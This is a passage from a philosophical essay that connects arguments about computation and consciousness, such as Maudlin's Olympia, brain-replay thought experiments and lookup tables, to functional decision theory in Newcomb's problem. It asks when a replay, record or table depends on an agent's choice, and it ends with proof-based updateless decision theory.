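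The arm, the floats and all the spare Klaras together make up Olympia. Olympia now does what the program requires, whatever is on the tape. If being over a given trough counts as being in the corresponding state of the program, Olympia runs the program, and by the first premise it has a toothache when it runs on the original tape. Yet on that tape the arm does exactly what it did before and the gears of the spare Klaras don't move, so the activity hasn't changed. By the third premise, the experience can't have changed either.

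Two smaller changes make the result harder to dismiss. Suppose someone hangs a thin piece of metal between the gear teeth of each spare Klara. The gears would now jam if the wooden block ever came out, so Olympia no longer runs the program, and the metal has ended a toothache without touching anything. Or suppose the chains slowly rust over many runs. Once they are too weak to pull out the blocks, the toothache is gone, although nothing has changed in the parts that move.

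A defender might say that a difference in what would have happened is itself a difference in the physical process. Maudlin replies with the example of a pinball machine. Removing a few pins that the ball never comes near can change the path it would have taken after a different launch, but not its actual motion or the physical explanation of that motion. He also imagines scanning a brain twice and finding that every neuron fires identically both times. Between the scans, someone has cut a connection that played no part in either. Few researchers would think the person might have been conscious during the first scan but not the second.

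The argument gets its force from the third premise, which is very plausible for pains. It doesn't depend on how strange it would be for plumbing to think. Maudlin says that, for all he knows, water in pipes could have a toothache.

Olympia's arm is a replay built from plumbing, and the same construction works for f. The predictor can turn her replay into an Olympia by attaching working copies of the agent's procedure, one of which takes over if the input isn't x*. The replay then passes the input test, but the copies never start when the input is x*. Anyone who says that the replay runs f only with the copies attached has to say that these unused copies make the difference.

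### Taking the branches away

In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) instead starts with a machine that meets Chalmers's requirement and removes parts of it. He borrows Turing's example of a wheel that clicks round through three positions unless someone applies a brake. A full description of the wheel has branches, because its next position depends on the brake. Once the brake setting is known, only a single series of positions remains.

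Bishop then describes a robot, R1, that keeps looking at a red square and reporting its colour. He grants that R1 experiences red because of the program it runs. A second robot, R2, goes through the same series of states, but a simple counting mechanism or even a rock could supply the series. On Chalmers's view, only R1 can have the experience. So Bishop gradually turns R1 into R2. At each branch in R1's program, he deletes the path that the program doesn't take while the square stays red, until only one path is left. He thinks it implausible that R1's experience would fade or stop during this process, since each deletion removes only a stretch of program that never runs. He concludes that if a program could make R1 conscious, any rock would be conscious too, and that functionalism, which explains experience by a system's functional organisation, therefore fails.

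Chalmers objected that R2 isn't sensitive to its input and only behaves like a clockwork toy. Bishop answers by imagining that the memory storing the picture from R1's camera gets stuck on a red square. R1 would then report red whatever is in front of it, but its program is intact and reads the same numbers as before, so its experience should be the same.

This answer is weaker than the main argument. The stuck memory cuts the program off from the world but leaves all its branches intact, so R1 would still respond correctly if the memory came unstuck. Deleting the branches removes that ability. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025), in *Does neural computation feel like something?*, make a similar distinction between a person in green-tinted glasses, whose brain still carries out the usual computation, and a person whose visual cortex is held to a recorded pattern by a machine.

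Gradual deletion is much less puzzling when applied to f. If someone deletes the driver branch from a working copy, the copy computes a slightly different function, one with no answer for the driver. It stopped being a full copy of f at the first deletion, so nobody has to find a point at which something faded away. It is unclear whether its run on x* still counts as a run of the agent's procedure, since every step of that run happens just as before.

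### Replaying a brain

In *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, the neuroscientists Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022) describe a replay of a human brain. They start with the hypothesis that the firing of neurons causes conscious experience. They imagine recording every neuron in a woman's brain while she sees a green light and presses a button to report it. They then alter the brain in three steps and ask after each one whether she still sees green.

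- In the first step, an electrode in every neuron forces its voltage to follow the recording and overrides whatever the other neurons send it. The woman presses the button again, because the recording also drives the neurons that move her finger.
- In the second, light-sensitive molecules block every connection between her neurons. The firing stays the same, because the connections were no longer doing anything.
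- In the third, surgeons cut out her visual cortex and move it away while the electrodes keep playing the recording. Further cuts would eventually leave single neurons scattered far apart, each still firing on schedule.

If firing alone is enough for consciousness, there is no obvious step at which consciousness ends, and even a brain in scattered pieces would be conscious. Something besides firing must matter if she stops seeing green at the first step. Gidon and colleagues ask what existing theories imply. Integrated information theory, which measures consciousness by all the ways in which the parts of a system could affect one another, implies that she stops being conscious at the first step. Theories that tie consciousness to the brain's electromagnetic field allow it to continue until surgery changes the field. Several theories that specify only which neurons must fire, or in what pattern,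 imply that it would continue through all three steps.

They also ask why a brain should be different from other organs. If someone recorded the activity of every cell in a heart and played it back, the heart would still pump blood, even though its cells no longer drove one another. The predictor's replay is like the heart in that its display still reads "one-box" and the predictor still fills the box. Whether the replay also deliberates is a separate question, like whether the woman sees green.

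The thought experiment updates an older one by the philosopher Arnold Zuboff, to which Maudlin had already replied. In Zuboff's version, someone cuts the connections between neurons, and small cartridges then fire each neuron at the right moment. Maudlin says this doesn't threaten computational theories, because the brain no longer runs the same program. In the original brain, neuron B wouldn't have fired if neuron A hadn't, but with the cartridges in place, B fires whatever A does. But he thinks Olympia shows that this answer doesn't go far enough, and that a mind also requires parts that actively cause changes in one another. The bare replay lacks these active connections too, so Maudlin's view doesn't support counting it as an instance of f.

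In their later paper, Gidon and colleagues built a version in which the connections stay active. They simulated a visual system with two input nodes and five neurons. Green light switched on both nodes and made all five neurons fire, whereas red or blue light made only one fire. They recorded the green response and played it back through a simulated amplifier, which compared each neuron's voltage with the recording and injected current only when the two differed. When they showed red light during the green replay, the amplifier supplied the missing input and all five neurons fired. When they showed green light instead, it injected nothing. The neurons then drove one another as they would have with the amplifier off, but their response would have been the same under any other light.

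This device, called a counterfactual eraser, serves the same purpose as Maudlin's piece of metal but uses equipment like that of a standard laboratory technique. The simulation of five neurons shows that a device can remove every alternative without disturbing the actual run, though it provides no evidence about consciousness.

### Replies to Maudlin and Bishop

Hardcastle (1993), in *Conscious Computations*, thinks Maudlin's argument proves too much. She describes a machine of tanks and hoses that can multiply any two numbers but only receives pairs in which one number is zero. It just empties tanks, as would a machine that always answers zero. The parts that would multiply other numbers are never used, but without them the machine wouldn't be a multiplier. By Maudlin's reasoning, there could be no computational theory of multiplication.

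Her solution is to separate an algorithm from the particular computations it covers. Multiplying two given numbers depends only on what happens at the time, while running a multiplication program also depends on what the machine would do with other numbers. Similarly, she says, having a particular experience depends only on present activity, but being a conscious system requires more.

Maudlin can answer the analogy. There is no independent reason to think that being a multiplier depends only on present activity, so idle parts may well matter to it, but a pain seems to be wholly present while it lasts. Hardcastle's solution also requires her to reject Maudlin's second premise. She accepts that the simple device has the experience without the extra machinery, and even that if the wind briefly blew the leaves in her yard into a match for her brain state on waking, the leaves would have the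 corresponding experience for a moment.

Under her distinction, the replay performs the computation from x* to "one-box" but doesn't run f. However, she also says that multiplying two particular numbers consists only in exhibiting the right input-output pair. By that standard, the slip of paper might also perform the computation.

A causal condition would be harder to meet. Barnes (1991), in *The Causal History of Computational Activity*, argues that a system computes on an input only if the input is an active cause of the computing. Olympia's arm would have made the same movements over any troughs, at least until a float stopped it, so the tape's contents don't drive it. On this view the complete Olympia isn't computing on the original tape either, so the spare Klaras don't change whether it computes, and there is no difference to explain.

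The predictor's replay fails this condition too, because today's input has no effect on the sequence. Yesterday's x* did help to cause the stored states, but if that sort of history counted as active causing, Olympia would also meet the condition, because whoever built its arm needed to know what Klara would do with the original tape. The reply to Maudlin would then fail.

It is also debatable whether Olympia's tape is idle. When the latch opens, the float stays in place because the water holds it up. Mallah notes more generally that parts which don't move still obey the laws of motion, because the forces on them happen to cancel. If holding a float in place counts as active causing, the tape has an effect at every step by keeping the spare Klaras from starting.

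Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, tries to remove the need for unused machinery. On his theory, computing consists entirely of changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that does it. A system can therefore implement a program on some inputs without being able to handle the rest. On this account, a working copy of f that keeps only the x* branch could implement f's program on x*. The forced replay is a worse candidate, because the store of recorded states imposes each step on the hardware from outside.

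Gary Bartlett (2012), in *Computational Theories of Conscious Experience*, argues that Klein's rescue fails. A theory has to require sensitivity to inputs to exclude Putnam's rock, but it must also let experience depend on activity alone to satisfy Maudlin. If Klein requires the right dispositions for only one input, it is hard to distinguish a program from a reliable clock with a convenient mapping. If he requires more, some of those dispositions will do nothing during the run, and someone could disable them with another piece of metal. He might answer that a disposition belongs to the material itself, so disabling it changes the active part, but this answer works better for a transistor than for a spare Klara at the end of a chain.

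Klein's later paper *Olympia and Other O-Machines* instead concedes that Olympia computes, but argues that it has the wrong architecture to count against theories about Turing machines. The paper classes machines that merely reproduce a pre-programmed series of changes with Turing's O-machines, which are computers that can consult an outside source of answers. It does so even if the machines would behave like ordinary Turing machines on other inputs. Klein's description fits the predictor's replay exactly, so if f's procedure is an ordinary program, the replay is a different kind of machine from the agent.

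Mallah defends the original requirement. He admits that it is odd for consciousness to depend on parts that never become active, but counters with the intuition that if-then relationships and feedback loops are the sort of thing that should matter to a mind.

Mallah also tries to reduce the number of odd cases. One is a computer in a "straightjacket", which an outside monitor would correct if it ever left a set sequence, though it never does. This is the same setup as the counterfactual eraser with a green light. Mallah proposes to leave the monitor out of the mapping and treat its actions as a fixed series of inputs that happen to change nothing. The rest of the computer then has all its normal transitions and performs a computation closely related to the original, with presumably the same experience. The proposal is sensible, but it depends on a judgment about which computations are closely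 related. Mallah warns that trivial systems mustn't qualify and gives a clear example of one that shouldn't, but offers no general test.

This doesn't help the forced replay. If the stored states count as outside inputs, every state of the hardware is an input, and the hardware makes no transitions of its own.

Mallah uses his partial-brain argument against Bishop. Bishop's reasoning resembles a familiar argument for computational theories, in which someone replaces a person's neurons one by one with chips that do the same job. The person never notices a change, so their experience must have stayed the same. Mallah instead removes neurons without replacing them. By extreme luck, the remaining neurons keep receiving exactly the signals that the missing ones would have sent. What is left of the brain behaves as before, and the person can never make a mental note that something is wrong. But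 a few remaining neurons can't support the whole original experience, so Mallah concludes that experience must have shrunk without anyone noticing.

If that can happen when neurons disappear, it can also happen when someone replaces them with devices that give fixed responses, or deletes the unused branches of R1's program. So Bishop can't infer that R1's experience stays the same just because R1 keeps reporting red. The argument shows only that steady reports are poor evidence against the experience shrinking, not that it does shrink. Mallah also accepts that the argument undermines the older argument for computational theories. It doesn't affect Maudlin's Olympia argument, because Maudlin never relies on what a subject would notice.

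Several devices discussed in this debate go through the same states on x*. They differ in whether those states cause one another in the current run, and in whether the devices would respond correctly to other inputs.

| Device, given x* | Its states produce one another today | It would respond correctly to other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Working copy of f | yes | yes |
| Working copy with an idle monitor that would force the x* sequence | yes | no |
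| Working copy with only the x* branch left | yes | no |
| Replay guarded by spare copies, like Olympia | no | yes |
| Bare replay | no | no |

The dispute is about the three devices in the middle. The bare replay fails on both counts, so neither rejecting Chalmers's requirement, as Bishop does, nor adding an active causal condition to it, as Maudlin does, gives any reason to say that the bare replay runs f. Someone who says it does must hold that the sequence of states is enough by itself. Bishop treats that idea as an absurd consequence of functionalism, because it implies that the rock runs f too.

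### From toothaches to choices

Maudlin's third premise is plausible because a toothache happens at a particular time. He admits that this is less true of other mental properties, such as intelligence, which seems to depend partly on what someone would do with other problems. Idle parts might therefore affect it. But he doesn't think this saves computational theories of intelligence. He says it would be strange if Olympia solved a problem intelligently with the pieces of metal out of the way and stupidly with them in place, when the same arm makes the same movements. Making a decision also happens at a particular time, so if the question is whether the replay really deliberates, Maudlin's worry about unused parts applies to choice nearly as well as to pain.

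Gidon and colleagues compare their eraser with a thought experiment by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A man named Jones plans to do something wrong. Without his knowledge, someone has put a device in his brain that would make him do it if he changed his mind. He doesn't change his mind, so the device never acts. Frankfurt concludes that Jones is responsible for what he did, even though he couldn't have done otherwise. So for responsibility too, the actual process seems to matter more than the idle device.

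A monitor can make a prediction independent of the agent's choice even if it would do nothing when the agent one-boxes. Suppose the predictor runs a working copy of f on x*, with a monitor attached that will steer the copy to "one-box" if it heads for "two-box". The monitor's builder picked "one-box" without consulting the agent or running f, and the agent knows all this. If the agent one-boxes, so does the copy, the monitor does nothing, and the agent gets $1,000,000. If the agent two-boxes, the monitor steps in, the predictor still reads "one-box", and the agent gets $1,001,000. Under FDT the agent should therefore take both boxes. Without the monitor, two-boxing would yield only $1,000, and the agent should take one.

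Parts that are idle in the actual case can bear on dependence, because dependence is a claim about what would have happened. A spare tyre, for example, makes a difference to what would happen after a puncture, even on a journey without one. The intuition that makes Olympia troubling for theories of pain is no reason to ignore idle parts here.

Chalmers's requirement may not be the right test of dependence, because it concerns input counterfactuals (what the system would do on a different input), while the agent in Newcomb's problem needs an output counterfactual (what would happen if f gave a different output on the same input). Suppose the stored states of the replay guarded by spare copies came from dice that happened to match f's run on x*. The guarded replay meets Chalmers's requirement, because a spare copy takes over on any other input. But if f(x*) had been "two-box" and the dice had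 fallen the same way, the input would still be x*, so the spare copies would not start and the display would still read "one-box". Conversely, the bare replay's failure on other inputs doesn't affect how many boxes the agent should take, because the predictor asks only about x*.

The replay is not an instance of f under Chalmers's definition, because it has the states of one run and none of the other transitions. It also fails Maudlin's demand for active causal connections, since each state is produced by the store and not by the previous state. Barnes's condition also excludes it, and Klein's later paper treats it as a different kind of machine. Under Hardcastle's distinction, it is a performance of one computation and not a run of the program. Only someone who thinks that the right activity is enough, whatever produces it, should call the replay an instance, and that person has to find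 another way to exclude the scattered brain and the rock.

The debate over consciousness does little to settle whether the replay's display depends on the agent's choice. Chalmers and Maudlin both look at how the hardware works now, so they would treat a replay of states that came from dice just as they treat a replay of yesterday's run. The two replays use the same hardware and differ only in the source of their stored states, but that difference could be worth $999,000 to the agent, the gap between one-boxing and two-boxing when the display varies with f(x*).

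## The view that records depend on the choice through the run that made them

One explanation of why the origin of a replay's states matters is that an artifact can depend on f's choice without being an instance of f, as long as an instance of f produced it. The slip of paper doesn't run f, but it records the result of yesterday's full run of f, so the agent should treat the writing on the slip as settled by f.

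### From the function to the record

In the FDT graph for the output record, the first arrow runs from f(x*) to yesterday's choice and is not causal. Yesterday's run ended in "one-box" because f returns "one-box" on x*. The later arrows are causal. Yesterday's choice caused someone to write "one-box" on the slip, and the slip causes the predictor to expect one-boxing and fill box B.

A causal decision theorist can accept every causal arrow here, including the one from yesterday's choice to the slip, but disagrees with FDT about what the agent is choosing today. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the disagreement with the distinction between types and tokens. The letter "e" is one type, and each printed "e" is a token of it. A CDT agent intervenes on a token, its own act today, while an FDT agent intervenes on the type, and yesterday's choice was another token of that type.

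The chain can be very unreliable and still matter. One-boxing gives up $1,000 for a better chance at $1,000,000, so FDT recommends it whenever returning "one-box" instead of "two-box" raises the probability of a full box by more than 0.1 percentage points. Suppose a clerk copies yesterday's choice correctly with probability q and otherwise writes the opposite. The probability of a full box is then q if f returns "one-box" and 1 − q if it returns "two-box", so the agent should one-box if q is above 50.05%.

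The slip does not depend on the agent's choice if the chain from the run to the slip is broken. If the clerk wrote "one-box" before the run finished and never checked, the slip would have been the same whatever the output. The same is true of a forged slip, even if it matches the lost original word for word. In either case, the agent should take both boxes.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't draw this graph for a stored record, but they allow a predictor's representation of the agent to be notes on scratch paper, and their scribe's note depends on a calculator's output by ordinary causation. The verdicts on the clerk and the forger follow from combining these two points.

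### A predictor with a hundred past games

In an example from online discussion of FDT, a predictor has no model of the agent and has only watched it play Newcomb's problem 100 times. She predicts one-boxing if and only if the agent one-boxed in more than 50 of those games. The example's graph has a single node for the agent's decision procedure, with arrows to each of the 100 past choices and to the present one. The past choices cause the prediction.

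If the procedure returns "two-box", the agent two-boxed in all 100 games, the count is zero, and the agent now gets $1,000. If the procedure returns "one-box", the count is 100 and the agent gets $1,000,000. FDT therefore recommends one-boxing, even though the predictor has never run the procedure or thought about how it works.

The example's author adds a trick learned from Soares. The predictor only needs to see one-boxing in more than half of the games, so the agent can two-box in the rest and find the box full every time. If it one-boxes in a fraction p of a long series, with p above one half, its average winnings per game are

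$1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000

This approaches $1,000,500 as p falls towards one half. If the predictor looks only at the last 100 games, the agent must have one-boxed in at least 51 of them. A fixed schedule of 51 one-boxing games and 49 two-boxing games meets this requirement and averages $1,000,490.

The agent has to keep count, though. If it tosses a biased coin before each game instead, bad luck will sometimes bring the total down to 50 or fewer, and each such failure costs $1,000,000. These are the long-run averages when the predictor uses the last 100 games:

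| How the agent plays | How often box B is full | Average winnings per game |
|---|---|---|
| Always two-boxes | never | $1,000 |
| Always one-boxes | always | $1,000,000 |
| One-boxes in 51 of every 100 games, on a fixed rota | always | $1,000,490 |
| One-boxes at random, 60% of the time | about 97.3% | about $973,300 |
| One-boxes at random, 70% of the time | about 99.998% | about $1,000,278 |

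The rota doesn't require FDT. In a long series, today's choice becomes part of the record used for later predictions, so one-boxing now can cause a full box later. A CDT agent that understands the predictor will therefore also keep its count above 50. The two theories can differ only where today's choice has no later effect, as in the last game of the series. In that game, CDT always recommends two-boxing, while FDT recommends one-boxing only if the past choices still depend on the same output as the present one.

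### When the earlier games count

That holds only if the same function, f, played the earlier games. If the predictor has another agent's record by mistake, nothing in it depends on f.

The inputs must also be alike in the ways relevant to f, which is harder to achieve than the example's graph suggests. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formula, an agent that makes a new observation intervenes on a different variable. An agent that remembers its past games has a different input in game 101 than in game 1. If each input has its own variable, setting the output for game 101 doesn't change the first 100 choices, and the agent should two-box in a game it knows is the last. The example's one-boxing verdict depends on using one variable for all 101 games.

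A single variable is reasonable for an agent that ignores the number of the game, because whatever makes it choose as it does now also made it choose as it did then. A single variable isn't reasonable for an agent on a rota, whose choices differ from game to game because it takes the number into account.

Using a separate variable for f's answer to each problem protects FDT from Schwarz's worry that changing one answer might change the others. But if the variables are always separate, a record of past games depends on the present choice only if the inputs were identical. A defender needs a graph in which f's answers to a hundred similar Newcomb games vary together while its answer to the twin in the prisoner's dilemma stays fixed. Nobody has given a rule for drawing such a graph. The slip of paper avoids this problem because yesterday's run was on x* itself.

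Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a footnote that they prefer a version of FDT in which the agent chooses a whole policy, a mapping from observations to actions. A policy covers the earlier games whether or not their inputs resemble those of the present game, so choosing it determines the entire record. But if the agent can tell which game is last, the best policy is to one-box often enough beforehand and still take both boxes in that game, for $1,001,000.

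The agent must also not have changed since the record was made. Suppose an engineer replaced its program this morning. The old program produced the record by one-boxing 100 times, so the new program has no influence on it, and the new agent should two-box and collect $1,001,000. An instruction in the original program to start two-boxing after game 100 would not count as a change, because f would be the same function returning different outputs for different inputs.

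### Predictors who only know what the agent has done

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Will MacAskill argues against FDT using predictors who rely on evidence such as the agent's past behaviour. A predictor might know how the agent has acted before, or that Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box. She might instead have painted the transparent box in the agent's favourite colour, which makes it hard to leave behind. He argues that she isn't running anything like the agent's algorithm in any of these cases, yet she can predict better than chance, which is enough for a Newcomb problem. The most natural reading of FDT would treat her success as a mere statistical correlation. FDT would then recommend two-boxing in most Newcomb problems, even though the appeal of one-boxing was part of the motivation for the theory.

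The graph from function to record gives a partial answer. MacAskill is right that a predictor who reads a file isn't running f, but the agent ran f when it made the choices in the file. Nationality has no such history, since nobody becomes Scottish because of what f returns on x*. In a comment on the *Critique*, a reader called Vaniver makes a similar distinction. The agent should one-box if the predictor uses features that the agent controls by deciding whether to one-box, and two-box if she uses features that it can't control.

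The answer covers fewer cases than it might seem to. "How you acted before" could mean a hundred Newcomb games or whether someone returns library books on time. A predictor might do better than chance with the library records, but it is far from clear that they would have been different if f(x*) had been. MacAskill anticipates the suggestion that a prediction might depend on the decision even though the predictor isn't running the agent's algorithm, and replies that nobody can check this without an account of FDT's counterfactuals. His objection is weak for the slip, where the past and present inputs are the same, but fairly strong for the library records.

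Abram Demski, who works on this family of decision theories, concedes in another comment that FDT seems to two-box more often than it should. He also suggests that some correlations that look merely statistical may involve a weak dependence. For example, perhaps 10% of Scots grew up with a certain fairy tale that is connected to why a particular Scot two-boxes. If that Scot had one-boxed, the other readers of the tale might have too, though a shift of 10% may be too small to change the prediction.

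Past games can be linked to the present one in the same partial way. Suppose that only 10 of the 100 earlier games had inputs that f treats like today's, and that the agent one-boxed in m of the other 90. Today's output then decides the prediction only if m is between 41 and 50. An agent that considers every value of m from 0 to 90 equally likely should put the chance of this at 10 in 91. One-boxing therefore raises the probability of a full box by about 11 percentage points. That increase is worth about $110,000 and one-boxing costs $1,000, so at these stakes the agent should one-box even though most of its record doesn't depend on today's choice.

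*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) replaces the question of what counts as the same algorithm with a search for a part of the world whose inputs and outputs the agent can match to those of its own decision process. The agent starts from CDT's recommendation and departs from it only if it finds a match that is probably real and worth exploiting. A gene correlated with two-boxing doesn't qualify, because someone would have to see the gene change with the agent's decision.

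The post doesn't discuss stored records, but the slip should qualify under this test, because an experimenter could run agents that choose differently and get different slips. The post also has the agent weight each match by the probability that it is real. If there is a 1% chance that yesterday's run produced the slip, one-boxing adds an expected $10,000 and costs $1,000.

The post's tests give different results for the chance table. One is to try many inputs and look for any on which the two processes give different outputs. The chance table passes this test because it agrees with f on all four inputs. It fails the test used for the gene, because running a different agent wouldn't change what the dice had already produced. The gene test is the relevant one for an agent deciding how many boxes to take.

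### Casper's definition of dependence

Stephen Casper, who defends FDT, agreed with MacAskill that Yudkowsky and Soares's definition leaves out predictors who work from past behaviour. He proposed that a predictor depends subjunctively on an agent to the extent that her predictions rest on correlations that the choice of the agent's source code can't confound. Suppose a designer chooses the code before the agent enters the world. If the predictor predicts from eye colour, the designer can write code that always two-boxes, and the correlation between eye colour and choice disappears for that agent. If she predicts from the agent's record in earlier games, different code would have produced a different record, so her prediction still depends on the code.

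The person who gave the 100-game example replied that the old definition never excluded such predictors. Each past version of the agent computed the same function as the present one, so their choices were already subjunctively dependent, and the record carries that dependence to the predictor. More generally, a decision procedure can affect the world at some place and time only if something there computes at least part of it. Casper accepted much of this and said the original criticism had probably targeted something closer to MacAskill's version of the definition.

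Casper then imagined having one-boxed in 100 games and now wanting to outwit the predictor in the next. Such an agent shouldn't regard her prediction as dependent on its new choice. Casper thought the new definition made this clearer, because under the older one it was hard to know whether to call the two dependent "so far" or to wait until all the games were over. The reply was that the two aren't fully dependent under either definition if the code has changed, or if unchanged code responds to the history by choosing differently.

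Casper's definition seems to give the same results for the five artifacts as tracing the causal chain. So does Schwarz's suggestion that the agent suppose it had been a different kind of agent.

Like that suggestion, Casper's definition probably excludes a copy of the agent that aliens built independently, because changing the agent's code wouldn't change the copy. Casper's test therefore works well for records, which have a history to trace, but less well for the distant calculators that motivated the original definition.

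### Where a table's contents came from

Yudkowsky also discusses the history of a table in his essay *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008). A GLUT is a "giant lookup table", here one that lists a human brain's response to every possible input. Yudkowsky asks whether a body controlled by such a table would be a zombie, a being that acts conscious but isn't. The essay is about consciousness and doesn't discuss Newcomb's problem.

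A table picked at random would almost certainly produce gibberish, so when a philosopher supposes that a table matches a human being, Yudkowsky asks where such an improbable table came from. The obvious answer is that someone took a specification of a brain and computed every entry. He compares the table to a cellphone, which can talk about consciousness without being conscious because it transmits the words of whoever is on the line. The table's talk about consciousness likewise comes from a conscious mind outside the table.

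Suppose the philosopher says instead that a random process filled a vast bin with every possible table, and somebody took out one that matches a human. Yudkowsky then points to whatever chose the table. If it could find the right one by design, it was probably conscious itself, and the table is still like a cellphone, but with two steps between it and a person. If the philosopher insists that the right table came out by luck, then the table matches in the thought experiment because the philosopher stipulated that it does. Finally, Yudkowsky considers someone who really does pull out a matching table by chance. He thinks that table wouldn't be conscious, though he marks this as his opinion and gives little argument except that there must be more to consciousness than inputs and outputs.

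Block thought a table's origin made no difference, since its processing would be equally poor whatever the origin. Yudkowsky agrees that the processing is poor but also asks what explains the table's success, which is the more useful question for an agent in Newcomb's problem. The compiled table transmits the results of yesterday's four deliberations. If f(x*) had been "two-box", the row would have read "two-box", for much the same reason that a phone would have carried different words if the caller had said something else. Unlike a caller, the table's compiler can't hear the question first, but this doesn't matter when yesterday's run had the same input as today's.

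A table generated by chance but selected by running f falls between the compiled table and the chance table. Suppose dice produce thousands of four-row tables, and a clerk who has run f on all four inputs keeps one that matches and burns the rest. No run of f wrote any of its entries. Yet if f(x*) had been "two-box", the clerk would have kept a different table, and the predictor would now be reading "two-box". The words on this sheet don't depend on f, but which sheet the predictor holds does, and that determines whether the predictor fills the box. A record can therefore matter because an earlier run of f was used to select it, even if no run wrote it.

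Yudkowsky's question has less force for small tables. A table is so unlikely to match a human brain by luck that any other explanation is better. But the table for f has only four rows with two options each, so one filled in at random would match it one time in 16, which hardly needs explaining. With 100 such rows, the odds against a lucky match would be about 10^30 to one, and an agent that found a matching table should be nearly certain that somebody had run f.

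An agent can learn something about a table's origin even when the table has only four rows. Suppose the agent assigns a 1% probability to the predictor's table having been compiled from f and 99% to its having been generated by dice. It then finds that the three rows other than x* match its own answers. Dice would produce this match one time in eight, so the agent should raise the probability that the table was compiled from f to about 7.5%. One-boxing then adds about $75,000 in expected value, minus the $1,000 it forgoes. Under FDT, an agent should two-box against a table that it knows came from dice, but an agent that only thinks so will often have reason to one-box.

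### Reasoning about a result and reading it

In notes on an essay about whether people can control the past, Soares says a predictor can instantiate a person's decision algorithm, in the relevant sense, without simulating the whole person. The predictor only has to reason accurately about what the algorithm will return. This is broader than the language of the FDT paper, in which such a predictor only represents the function.

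Soares distinguishes a person from the much smaller part of them that makes a given decision. Two people who face the same simple game may do the same calculation and reach the same answer, even though they would draw different pictures if asked to make a child laugh. This distinction makes the condition about similar inputs easier to meet. An agent that has slept and eaten breakfast since yesterday has a slightly different total input, but if those changes don't affect how it chooses between the boxes, yesterday's run can still be a run of the part that decides today. If an agent lets its mood affect the choice, its records will be much less informative.

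Merely reading a record probably does not count as reasoning about the algorithm's result. A predictor who reads "one-box" on a slip and trusts it makes a sound inference to the right answer, but her inference is about the reliability of the clerks and their slip. She could make it without knowing what Newcomb's problem is, and she would reason the same way if the slip recorded the agent's choice of breakfast. If this inference were enough to instantiate f, anyone who heard the result from her would also instantiate f, and running a procedure would be no different from knowing its result.

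A better test is whether the predictor could have found the answer if nobody had ever run f on x*. A predictor who understands the agent's reasoning could work it out from scratch, perhaps by a shorter route than the agent takes. The reader of the slip and the predictor who counts past games both fail this test, because they have only records to go on. Soares doesn't propose the test, but it fits his idea that the relevant kind of predictor reasons about the algorithm.

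The reader doesn't need to pass the test for the agent to have a reason to one-box. Soares says that, to a first approximation, an agent can control what comes after any of its instances but nothing before the earliest of them. The slip came after yesterday's run, so the agent can control it. He also says that an agent controls a predictor who looks at the agent and copies its answer. Copying the answer from a slip is the same arrangement with only a delay and a clerk added.

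For a record to depend on the choice, the run must have made a difference to what the record contains or to which record the predictor uses. Coming after an instance isn't enough, since dice thrown an hour after yesterday's run may be unaffected by it. The replay's dependence therefore comes entirely from the run that supplied its states, and the machinery that forces the hardware through those states has the same role as the clerk's pen.

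## The view that dependence is what can be proved about the world program

In each graph so far, somebody drew the arrow from f to yesterday's run by hand, and FDT has no general method for finding such arrows. Between 2009 and 2012, Wei Dai, Vladimir Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov, three contributors to the online forum LessWrong, developed an approach that needs no graph. They describe the agent's whole situation as a computer program. In their approach, something depends on the agent's choice if the agent can prove from the program's text that this thing would differ under different actions.

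### The world as a program

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) asks what follows if an agent with source code S returns output Y on input X instead of output Z. Most directly, any program that runs S on X as a subroutine receives Y. Dai also counts consequences for programs that never run S but run a logically related subroutine, S′, which might always return the same output as S, return only the first bit of it, or match S on only some inputs. Dai treats the physical universe as another such program, and the agent should choose the output that makes the universe run in the way the agent most prefers. This proposal grew into updateless decision theory (UDT), a family of theories in which the agent chooses a whole policy without first conditioning on its observations.

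Dai left the job of working out these consequences to an unspecified "mathematical intuition" subroutine. Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, replaced it with a search for proofs. In his model, agent() is a program that returns 1 for one-boxing or 2 for two-boxing, and world() is a program that returns the agent's winnings. The agent can read the source code of both. It looks for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form

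if agent() = a, then world() = u

and then takes the action with the largest u that it has found.

The agent is deterministic, so it will return only one of the two numbers, and one of its suppositions is false. Its conditionals are those of formal logic, so any conditional with a false first half is true, whatever the second half is. Slepnev argues that this usually does no harm. Suppose the agent could derive a contradiction from "agent() = 2". Since anything follows from a contradiction, it could prove that two-boxing yields any sum, so it would find an enormous u for two-boxing and return 2. But then the supposition would be true, and a true supposition can't lead to a contradiction unless arithmetic is inconsistent. The agent therefore compares two actions, one of which is logically impossible, without finding out which one.

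This view partly answers Schwarz's complaint that there are no good models for supposing something impossible. The model is the list of statements that the agent proves before it acts.

### Controlling a program that takes no input

world() has no parameters, so its text alone fixes what it returns. It seems odd to say that an agent controls the output of such a program. Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, replies that the agent knows the text but usually can't work out the output before it decides. There is one kind of statement whose truth it can settle at will, namely statements about its own decision. By returning 1 it makes "agent() = 1" true, and everything it has proved to follow from that statement is then true as well. If it has proved that one-boxing implies winnings of $1,000,000, then by one-boxing it determines that the program returns $1,000,000.

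Nesov's main example is a world program that gets its prediction from agent2(), which returns the same output as agent() but needn't resemble it in any other way. An agent that looked only for places where its own code appears would conclude that it controls its act but not the prediction, and would two-box. Someone asked why the agent couldn't replace each call to itself with a 1 and then with a 2, run the program both times and compare the results. That method fails in the same way, because it leaves agent2() unchanged. A proof search can find the connection by proving that agent2() and agent() return the same output.

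The world program does not have to contain the agent. In the discussion under Slepnev's post, one contributor describes a world program that uses agent1() for the prediction and agent2() for the act, while the agent knows its own code only as agent3(). If the agent can prove that all three are equivalent, it makes the same decision as before. A more extreme example from online discussion is a short program that runs every possible program and logs every step. It takes no input, and anyone could write down its specification. But part of its log depends on what a certain mathematician has for breakfast, because one of the programs it runs describes that decision.

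Others preferred to write the world as a function that takes the agent's strategy as an argument and can't refer to the agent in any other way. Dependence is then easy to see, because it exists only where the argument appears. The objection was that the real world might not come in this form. A world program could instead contain a copy of the agent's code with every symbol renamed, running inside several layers of emulator. The copy would still give the agent's answer, but nothing in the program's text would mark it as the agent's.

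### Three programs for Newcomb's problem

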